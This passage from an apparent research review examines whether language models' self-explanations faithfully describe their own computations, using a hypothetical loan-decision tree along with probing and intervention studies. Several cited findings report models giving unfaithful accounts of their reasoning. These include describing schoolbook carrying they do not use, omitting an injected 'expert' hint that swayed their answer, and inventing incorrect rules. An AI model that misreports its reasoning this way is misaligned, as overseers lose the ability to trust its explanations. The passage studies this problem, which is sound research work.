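Some planted trees also include tests that don't affect the answer. *Pando* assigned answers to leaves largely at random, so both outcomes of a test could lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues examined 80 students. On all 100 inputs they checked, ten of the 20 two-level trees and two of the 20 three-level trees gave the same answers as a rule that used a single field. Suppose the loan tree tested the savings of applicants with a debt ratio above 40% but led to denial either way. A student could ignore savings and lose no accuracy.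 If it then wrote "because the debt ratio is above 40% and savings are not above $5,000", the text would match the planted tree but cite a test that the student may never have made. The truthful students' trees came from the same random procedure, so some of their rationales probably have this fault.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses the stricter standard. It examines whether language models can learn to describe their own internal representations and mechanisms, and whether they describe them better than other models can.

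### Adding one way and explaining another

Language models can describe the wrong procedure when they explain an answer, even when nobody has trained them to do so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the size of the result and arrives at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

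When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. They also traced the answer "95" within this conversation and found the same parallel routes. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the last digits, but the tracing showed no carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. The schoolbook method is a kind of surrogate that the model can recite but doesn't appear to use.

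Their evidence goes beyond the traced graph. The same last-digit feature is active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation, which requires adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the table. But circuit tracing works on a simplified replacement for the network, and the researchers found its results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

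Parallel routes may be common in arithmetic. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes an addition module that solves several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, and combines them.

The mismatch in the addition case doesn't affect the answer, but an explanation can also leave out what decided the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The added sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

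Eftekharizadeh points out that the models may have used the expert's opinion in writing their explanations without mentioning it, so the text alone can't show whether they did. Looking inside the networks didn't settle the question either. In the most promising test, the researcher found a pattern in one model's activations that identified the option the expert had named, and changing this pattern affected how the model began its explanation. But a pattern found by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

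## Whether the explanation follows the teacher or the student's own behaviour

When the student and the loan tree make the same decision, an explanation that fits the tree usually fits the student too. A tester needs applicants on whom the two differ to find out which one the explanation describes.

### Two tests for a loan student

The savings student, which looks only at whether savings are above $5,000, denies an applicant with a debt ratio of 30%, savings of $3,000 and one missed payment, whom the tree approves. A tester could ask the student what it would decide and how two changes to the application would affect the decision:

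| Question | Answer that fits the tree | Answer that fits the savings student |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Approve | Deny |
| What if savings were $6,000? | Still approve | Change to approve |
| What if there were four missed payments? | Change to deny | Still deny |

The student is describing its own behaviour if it predicts that the extra savings would change its decision, but repeating the tree if it predicts that it would approve the applicant either way. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation that doesn't contain the student's decision, because the student could otherwise justify that decision.

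Asking what would happen if an applicant's details changed can also reveal differences between the tree and the savings student when their decisions agree. Both deny the applicant with a 46% debt ratio, $3,000 in savings and two missed payments. If the debt ratio were 30%, the tree would approve the application and the savings student would still deny it. In the earlier example with 95% fidelity, the decisions differed for 5% of applicants. Asking about a debt ratio on the other side of the limit reveals a difference for another 5%.

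The tester can also create disagreements by retraining the student on decisions alone, for example after the lender lowers the debt limit from 40% to 35%. The student should then deny an applicant it used to approve, who has a debt ratio of 38%, savings of $3,000 and one missed payment. If it explains that 38% is above 35%, the new decisions have changed its explanation too. If it still writes that 38% is not above 40%, it is repeating what it learned before the retraining.

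### Explanations that moved with the behaviour

Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of test on language models, though not with trees. In their main task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a line such as "Hint: A". Guo and colleagues recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to predict what would happen to its answer without the hint, for example that it would change to B.

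Because training on these labels can change the model they describe, the researchers added a penalty for changes in behaviour. If M₀ is the original model and M the model in training, they minimised

E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

In the first term, q is a question about removing the hint and e is the explanation that was true of the original model. In the second term, x is an ordinary input and y is its answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiments.

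The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but did not eliminate it, so the trained model behaved differently from the original on some held-out questions. In those cases, its explanations matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time, even though every training label described the original model. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. In one, the model judged the conduct of people who had posted stories on Reddit, then predicted whether its verdict would change if an instruction before the story were removed. Its predictions matched its own behaviour in 82% of the disagreements. In the other, it predicted whether it would still refuse or comply with a request if the prompt did not describe the user's role, such as a teacher or a novelist. Here its predictions matched its own behaviour in 63% of the disagreements. This task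 was harder because the model had to predict a property of a whole written response instead of a single letter.

To test whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of that behaviour. The copy predicted the behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, while the trained model predicted itself correctly about 88% of the time.

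Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than they fitted the trained one. The model's behaviour had also changed much more. During training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original's in about 54% of cases, versus about 86% with the penalty.

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on the share of explanation labels that are true of the model when it trains on them. In a further experiment, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share was true of the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true. At 60% or below, the explanations stopped matching either version of the model well.

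For a loan student, the counterpart of the penalty would be to keep training it on the tree's decisions alongside the explanations, as Cahlik and colleagues did in their joint training. Their mortgage students usually gave the tree's answer even when they answered silently, so most of the tree's explanations would have been true of them. Their students trained on the seven-test tree were guessing, so there would be little consistent behaviour for an explanation to follow.

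The 70% threshold is only a rough guide, though. At higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, the model's behaviour drifted further from the labels, yet its explanations favoured its own behaviour by a wider margin. The researchers also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Coupling appeared only when the rank, which determines the size of that set, was 96 or more. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully explain when coupling occurs.

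### Learning from another model's explanations

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues is closer to the loan case, where the explanations come from a different model. They replaced some or all of Qwen's explanation labels with labels that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of the examples.

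Even when all the labels came from Llama, Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. They did become less accurate. The share that matched Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's. (That coupling survived with so few shared labels is another reason not to treat 70% as a fixed threshold. The researchers had used a higher learning rate to find it, because false labels did little damage at the usual rate.)

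This is encouraging for training a student on another model's explanations, but a tree is a very different teacher from Llama. Llama and Qwen are language models of about the same size that learned from similar text, and the explanations only predicted an answer. Qwen could produce such an explanation by working out what it would answer without the hint. An explanation of the tree's decision, such as "The debt ratio is 46%, which is above 40%", includes a threshold that the student can't find just by working out its own decision on one application.

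No one has tested whether coupling extends to explanations from trees. The questions in the loan table would make a good first experiment, because they have the same form as the questions about hints. A program could label them by running the tree on the original application and the changed one.

### When only the answers change

For the retraining test, Guo and colleagues invented questions about fictitious science, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal", so that Qwen could not already have learned answers to them. They trained Qwen on answers to these nonsense questions, but on explanations only for ordinary questions. Qwen then correctly explained the effect of a hint on 90.5% of the nonsense questions. A version that had not been trained on the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance.

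It also explained 79.8% of new nonsense questions correctly. The trained model followed the hint on these questions when there was one, and otherwise spread its choices almost evenly over the four options. A correct explanation had to identify which option the model would arbitrarily choose without the hint. Explanations also followed less deliberate changes in behaviour, such as those caused by training on ordinary conversations or unusually warm replies.

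Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had done a similar experiment with simpler predictions. They trained models to predict properties of their own output, such as its second character, without producing the output first. They then fine-tuned one of these models to behave more like a different model, without training it further on prediction, and its predictions shifted towards its new behaviour.

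Plunkett and colleagues' experiment comes closest to teaching a linear score through decisions alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each imaginary agent, such as which of two condos Macbeth would buy, without showing the models the agent's random weights. In new conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the models' own choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what people usually want in a condo.

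A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the estimated ones, so an applicant could not rely on such a report. When the researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

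These figures don't show whether the reports follow the teacher or the student, because the models had learned the intended weights fairly closely. Telling the two apart would require looking at the attributes where a model's learned weight differs most from the intended one.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new agents without a teacher, so the models chose by their own ideas of what each character would like. Training on correct reports for the original agents raised the correlations for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These reports can't have repeated a teacher's weights, but another model might have guessed the preferences about as well, since they probably reflect common ideas about people and products.

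### Learning a task without being able to describe it

Other models have learned a procedure from answers and then failed to describe it. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on several tasks without letting them write any steps. In one task, each prompt contained a table matching Greek letters with numbers and another matching numbers with colours. The model had to look up the numbers for two letters, subtract the smaller from the larger and give the colour for the difference, though the instructions never mentioned subtraction.

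The models got better at the tasks but generally could not explain what they were doing and made up incorrect rules instead. The same happened with chess puzzles and with a small board game in which a piece could capture only from certain squares. Even when the models could reason in writing during training on the board game, they learned to play it but not to state its rules.

When the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, a model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. A loan student could also be guessing, since anyone might expect high debt and low savings to count against an applicant. A tree with unexpected rules, such as one that denies loans to people with more savings, would be a fairer test.

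The failures may be partly due to the training, which was narrow and, for chess, long enough to damage the models' ability to write sensibly about the game at all. Still, the failures suggest that Plunkett and colleagues' result may not hold for trees. Their models had to report five separate numbers, whereas the subtraction task required an account of several steps, each using the result of the one before. The loan tree is more like the subtraction task, because the debt ratio determines which test comes next.

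### One mechanism or two that learn together

Even if the loan student passes the retraining test and cites the new 35% limit, it could still have one copy of the tree for deciding and another for explaining. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so training on decisions could update both copies. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own models, which may have learned to report how much each factor counts in their choices as a side effect of learning to choose, without examining how they choose.

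To get around this problem, a researcher can change the student's activations while it runs instead of retraining it. Guo and colleagues did so with their hint task. They took pairs of prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not to the other. They then copied the activations at one layer and one token from the first prompt's run into the second's, and measured how far the output moved:

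(patched score − target's score) ÷ (source's score − target's score)

The source is the prompt that supplied the activations, and the target is the prompt that received them. A value of zero means the copying had no effect, and one means it fully reproduced the source's output. The researchers calculated this value separately for the answer and the explanation, at many layers and tokens.

In the coupled model, copying changed the answer and the explanation in largely the same places, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. This is the best evidence so far that training on explanations can tie them to the activations that produce the answers, instead of building a separate mechanism for explaining.

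This doesn't prove that the model makes one calculation and uses it twice, because the answer and the explanation could both depend on activations at the hint but process them separately. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the answer the model gives when there is no hint, which its explanation has to predict. Copying in one direction changed this answer and the explanation together, but copying in the other direction did not, and the researchers don't know why.

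### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Much of the research on self-explanation is instead about whether a model can explain itself better than another model that has learned from the same examples. If it can, researchers say it has privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that the examples don't supply.

Binder and colleagues found such an advantage. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own outputs and then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by self-simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reporting a property of that answer. They did not have the same success on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of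 a story the model would write.

Researchers can make the same comparison for a model's internal workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used standard interpretability methods to produce correct explanations, then fine-tuned models to give them. Some explanations described what kind of text activates a feature inside the network. Others predicted how the output would change if researchers replaced activations or removed a hint. The explained model stayed frozen, so each model trained to explain itself was describing its version from before the fine-tuning.

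Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B described them. It also needed fewer examples, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower. For the other two kinds of explanation, the table gives the percentage that were completely correct.

| Explaining model | Explained model | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
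|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama | Qwen | 54.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama | Llama | 48.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen | Llama | 41.7 | 33.1 |

Each model predicted the effects of replacing its own activations better than the other model did. But Qwen's predictions about itself were still 59.9% correct when it was not given the replacement activations. Most of its correct predictions therefore relied on how Qwen tends to respond to such a prompt, not on the activations.

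In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access. They had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and test what caused it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour.

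Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 examples about Qwen, and did the same with examples about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The researchers suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the general habits of the model it is predicting before inside information becomes useful. Their training set may have been too small to teach those habits, given how varied the behaviour was.

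They also tried a penalty that kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original's, but it did not improve the predictions. The penalty left Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so there was little difference for its explanations to follow. This is consistent with the findings of Guo and colleagues, who measured which version of a model the explanations fit when the versions differ.

Other results are just as divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model given a record of its own past behaviour predicted itself less well (a correlation of 0.19) than a different model did from the same record (0.28). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a small advantage for models' own explanations. Explanations by Qwen 3 models improved predictions of their behaviour by 34.2%, compared with 31.2% for explanations of the same answers by models from other families. *Me, Myself, and π*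 (2026) concludes that the most advanced models have privileged access to how they will behave.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because researchers hold different things constant. In the hint experiment in the table, Qwen explained Llama correctly 33.1% of the time, while Llama explained itself correctly 18.2%. Karvonen and colleagues compare two models explaining the same target, and by that method Llama has no advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares the same explainer on two targets, and it counts the result as privileged access because Llama explained itself better than it explained Qwen. That difference could also arise if Llama is easier to explain than Qwen.

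The tasks also differ in how much inside information could help. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the conversation. If the conversation shows most of what a predictor can learn, privileged access can add little. Their training method may also have mattered. They used LoRA at rank 64, and coupling appeared in Guo and colleagues' experiments only at rank 96 and above, although the two studies measured different things.

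Even a clear advantage has more than one explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best even without any special way of looking inward. The feature descriptions fit this view, because the closely related Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

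Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model needs privileged access to introspect, but must also represent something about its own internal states, for example that it reached an answer by guessing. Self-simulation would give a model privileged access but would not meet the second condition, because the model would only run its usual calculation and report the result.

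Singh and colleagues also show that a test can easily fail to require access. In one earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the network's initial encoding of the input words predicted such labels at least as well. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the most common label.

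A lender needs the loan student's explanation to depend on whatever produced the decision, but it doesn't need the student to introspect in this demanding sense. Checking the student against another model is a poor test of that dependence, because any capable model could learn the loan tree from the same applications and paths. The other model could then explain most of the student's decisions correctly, even if the student's own explanations came directly from the comparisons it used to decide.

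The applicants on whom the student disagrees with the tree are more informative. A second model couldn't learn from the tree's paths that the savings student denies the applicant with a 30% debt ratio and $3,000 in savings. If the student correctly explains that more savings would change its decision, that knowledge probably comes from its own behaviour. But a similar student might have learned the same shortcut from the same data, and would then describe the savings rule too. The tester can check this by training a second student that follows the tree on these applicants and asking it to predict the first student's decisions.

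## Reading the surrogate's steps from the student's activations

Researchers can also look for the tree's steps in the student's activations. They usually use a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from those activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the student has worked out, before it answers, that an applicant's debt ratio is above 40%. The researcher runs the student on several thousand applications and saves the activations of one layer at the last token of each prompt, just before the student starts to write. If h is the list of activations for one application, the probe predicts

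p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where p is the probability that the debt ratio is above 40%, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, so the student stays as it was. For a quantity with several values, such as the leaf an applicant reaches, the probe has a set of weights for each value and chooses the value with the highest score.

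The probe's score has to come from examples it did not train on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) is a good example of current practice. The researchers trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones would produce the right answer if copied into a run without written reasoning. Activations from the same piece of reasoning resemble each other, so the researchers kept all activations from a question in either the training set or the test set. They also penalized large weights and chose the size of the penalty without using the test questions.

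Most of the copied activations did not produce the right answer, so a probe could have been right most of the time by always predicting failure. The researchers therefore reported the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks.

### Choosing what to look for

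The debt ratio is a poor target because it is in the prompt. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) found that every token that was varied in a question left a trace at the last token of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. The comparison with 40% is not much better, because if the activations contain the debt ratio, the probe can make the comparison itself by choosing a suitable value for b.

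The leaf is a better target because no single number in the application determines it, and it separates applicants who get the same answer for different reasons. The researcher should look for it before the student has written any of the path, because the written path reveals it. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), probes could read the final answer at every layer once a model had written its steps, whereas in a model trained without steps the answer became readable only gradually, towards the last layers.

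A linear probe can still compute the leaf itself if the activations contain the results of all three comparisons. For example, it can identify the applicants with high debt and good savings by adding two of the results and checking whether the total is two.

The result of the second test on the path is harder to obtain this way. That test checks savings if the debt ratio is above 40%, and missed payments otherwise. For someone with $9,000 in savings and no missed payments, moving from low to high debt changes the second result from no to yes. For someone with $3,000 in savings and four missed payments, it changes from yes to no. A linear probe can't produce both changes, because high debt adds the same amount to every applicant's score. The tree's answer doesn't help either, because it stays the same for each of these applicants when their debt changes. If all eight combinations of test results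 are equally common, a linear probe that has only the three comparisons can be right at most 87.5% of the time. Higher accuracy means that the network has combined the comparisons in some way.

### From finding the leaf to using it

Suppose a probe identifies the leaf correctly for 99% of new applicants. To conclude that the student decides by the leaf, a researcher has to establish four things:

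1. The probe predicts the leaf for applicants it has not seen.
2. The leaf is in the activations, and the probe didn't work it out for itself.
3. Later parts of the network use the leaf.
4. They use it to choose the answer, and not only to write the path.

The 99% score establishes only the first.

### When the probe does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus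 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on parts of speech and 71.2% of the time on the control task, which uses random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because this second probe learned random labels almost as well as parts of speech, its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo.

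*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that these control tasks differ too much from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. But control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline.

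Researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might only be recognizing position. In one control, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. For the loan student, the researcher could shuffle the leaf labels among applicants with the same savings result. If a probe did no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it would have found only the savings result.

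A further baseline is the student before fine-tuning. If the same kind of probe finds the leaf equally well in the original model, training on the tree did not put it there. This could happen because networks can mix their inputs in ways that make many combinations readable. Shalev Merin tested a model just before it wrote the sum or difference of two numbers, and found that probes could read four random functions of those numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy. The researcher should therefore probe for the second result of a wrong tree, one that checks missed payments when debt is high and savings when it is low. If that result is just as readable, the activations contain a general mixture of the comparisons and not the loan tree's step in particular.

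### Present but unused

A network can hold information that it doesn't use. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". From layer 12 on, a simple classifier (a probe) could identify the country from the activations at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing all the activations at that token with those for a city in another country had no effect on the answer through layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The model therefore used the country information at the city's name but not at the last token, which a probe alone could not have shown.

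*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, activations at the objects affected the network's count even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from activations that had no effect on it. A probe's weights don't show whether the activations it reads affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones the model uses.

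One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to erase it from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared three erasure methods on the language model BERT. They erased information about parts of speech and, as a control, the same number of random directions in the activations.

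| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without parts of speech (%) | Accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |

INLP, the older method, trains one classifier after another and removes the direction each one finds. It removed so much that random erasure reduced accuracy even more, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection removes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activations and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes only a few directions, and is proven to leave no information that a linear probe can find. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing parts of speech reduced accuracy far more than random erasure did, and accuracy recovered when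 the researchers supplied the correct labels again. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech to predict words.

Erasing the leaf from a loan student would be harder to interpret. The leaf determines the tree's answer, so if the student has already chosen that answer, erasing the leaf removes the answer too, however the student reached it. Erasing the leaf at an earlier layer avoids this, but it also removes some information about whether savings are above $5,000, so even the savings student would probably make more mistakes. An interchange intervention is more specific because it replaces the leaf with another applicant's, which should produce a particular new answer.

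### Getting ready to write the path

Training a student to write paths could lead it to work out the leaf even if it doesn't need the leaf for the answer, because it will soon have to write the path. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching, where a network computes something at one token that is useful only for later ones. The alternative is "breadcrumbs", where what the network computes for the current token also happens to help with later ones.

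*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how ordinary training can produce features that don't help predict the next token. Errors in predicting later tokens also change how the network computes the earlier activations those predictions use. The network also uses the same weights at every token, so a calculation it needs at one token may also run at others, which the researchers call circuit sharing. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and probes could read even the squares that didn't affect the next legal move, though less well than the squares that did.

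Both mechanisms could affect a student that explains its answer afterwards. The savings student, for example, needs the full leaf only for its explanation, but its activations could already encode the leaf at the last token of the prompt. A probe would then find the leaf there and pass every control that tests whether the probe computes the leaf itself. Erasing the leaf from the activations could show that it matters for the path without showing that it matters for the answer.

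A researcher could compare the three kinds of student used in *Pando* by training them all on the loan tree's decisions. The first would get only the decisions, the second would also get the true path after each decision, and the third would instead get a false path from an unrelated tree after each decision. The researcher would then probe each student's activations for both trees' leaves before it writes its decision.

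| Student | If the loan tree's leaf is readable | If the unrelated tree's leaf is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | It can't be there for a path | The probe or the original model is responsible |
| True paths | It may be there for the answer, the path or both | The probe or the original model is responsible |
| False paths | It can't be there for the path | It is probably there for the path |

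The false-path student is the most informative. If the unrelated tree's leaf is readable in that student but not in the other two, students prepare their paths before answering, so finding the loan tree's leaf in the true-path student is weak evidence about how it answers. If only the loan tree's leaf is readable in the false-path student, path preparation is a less likely explanation for finding that leaf in the true-path student.

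*Pando* found that many readouts mainly reflect which field is present. This is another reason to probe for leaves rather than individual fields.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. They trained one network with written steps and gradually removed the steps until it gave only the answer. It solved every problem, while a network trained on answers alone solved fewer than 1%. Probes could read the running sum behind each digit much more accurately in the first network. But only that network could do the task, so the difference doesn't show how two equally successful networks would compare. The three loan students would therefore need similar fidelity. Even then, the decisions-only student might have learned a different procedure from the true-path student,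 so finding the leaf in one wouldn't prove that the other uses it.

### Networks trained on an algorithm's steps

Training on A*'s steps did not teach the maze networks that algorithm in general, and a study of other algorithms had a similar result. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) trained graph networks, which hold activations for each point in a graph and update them by exchanging information between connected points. The tasks included breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, and the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by tracking distances. The training data included traces of the algorithms' intermediate states.

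The networks predicted the traces well early on but then deviated from them. Networks trained without traces also learned the tasks, averaging 98.7% on breadth-first search and 90.1% on Bellman-Ford on graphs larger than those in training. Networks trained with traces averaged 94.8% and 86.6%, although these averages included some runs with less favourable settings. The researchers could make a network with only 500 weights carry out either algorithm by setting the weights themselves, so network size was not the obstacle.

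Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that a network has learned an algorithm faithfully if it meets three conditions:

- It gives the right answer every time, including on larger inputs.
- It predicts the intermediate states correctly, and its activations contain the same information as those states, even if in another form.
- It has the same internal mechanisms as the algorithm.

To compute the tree's rule, a loan student would have to match the tree on every applicant, hold the results of the tree's tests, and have a mechanism that uses the debt result to select the next test. A probe can provide evidence only about the second condition, what information the student holds. In the graph networks, accuracy was not strongly related to how well a network predicted traces or how closely its attention followed the algorithm's.

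The networks may have represented more than their poor trace predictions show. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the network for breadth-first search may track the points it has reached but fail to turn that information into correct predictions. They also found that a surprising amount of the computation took place in the output layers. Probes have the same problem, because the part that reads the activations may compute some of the answer itself.

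### When a probe finds nothing

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, looked for an intermediate step in a transformer trained only on answers. Each problem had four numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct answer y came from this calculation, where "mod" means the remainder after division:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

y = z₃ mod 8

The transformer answered every test problem correctly. Belay then trained linear probes at 20 places in the network (five tokens after each of four layers). The best probe identified z₂ 23.80% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing and the 70% Belay had required in advance. For z₂ mod 8, the best result was 45.54%, compared with 12.5% for guessing and a requirement of 90%.

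The network may simply not have computed z₂, because it didn't have to. Since 16 is a multiple of 8, the whole calculation reduces to

y = (5a + 5b + 5c + d) mod 8

The network could add these four terms in any order without forming a + b + c. Belay also points out that the information could be spread over several places or encoded in a way that a linear probe can't read.

A probe can even miss information that is certainly in the activations. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed in a single digit, then subtracted the ten copies' average activations from each copy's, so any remaining difference must have come from the digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit at the last token of the prompt 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the four models tested. An ordinary probe was right only 12% to 27% of the time, and at most 52% even with about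 45,000 training questions.

A researcher who can't find the leaf in a loan student should therefore try the same method, using eight identically worded versions of each application to cover every combination of test results. They should also check that the probe can find something that must be present, such as the student's answer just before the student writes it. If the probe still can't find the leaf, the student may be using a shortcut such as the savings rule, or it may encode the leaf in a form the probe can't detect.

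The writing student works through the tree only as it writes the path, so one would expect not to find the leaf in its activations beforehand. If its answers are also no better than guesses when it doesn't write the path, this negative result is much more convincing than it would be for a student that answers correctly without writing.

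## Interventions on the student's internal steps

Finding the result of the debt comparison in a student's activations doesn't show that the student uses it. To test that, a researcher can replace the result with the one from another applicant's run and see what the student answers. If the student follows the tree's steps, it should give the same answer as the tree does after the same replacement. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and the theory of causal abstraction describes what such interventions can establish.

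### When a tree describes a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the tree and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations. For the loan tree, five variables are enough: the three numbers on the application, the answer, and an intermediate step D, which is 1 if the debt ratio is above 40% and 0 otherwise.

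An alignment connects the two models. It gives each of the tree's variables its own part of the network and a way of reading the variable's value from that part. The parts can't overlap, and much of the network may belong to none of them. An alignment provides two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the whole network into a state of the tree. The other, written ω, turns a change to the network into a change to the tree, such as "set D to 0". The tree is an abstraction of the network if

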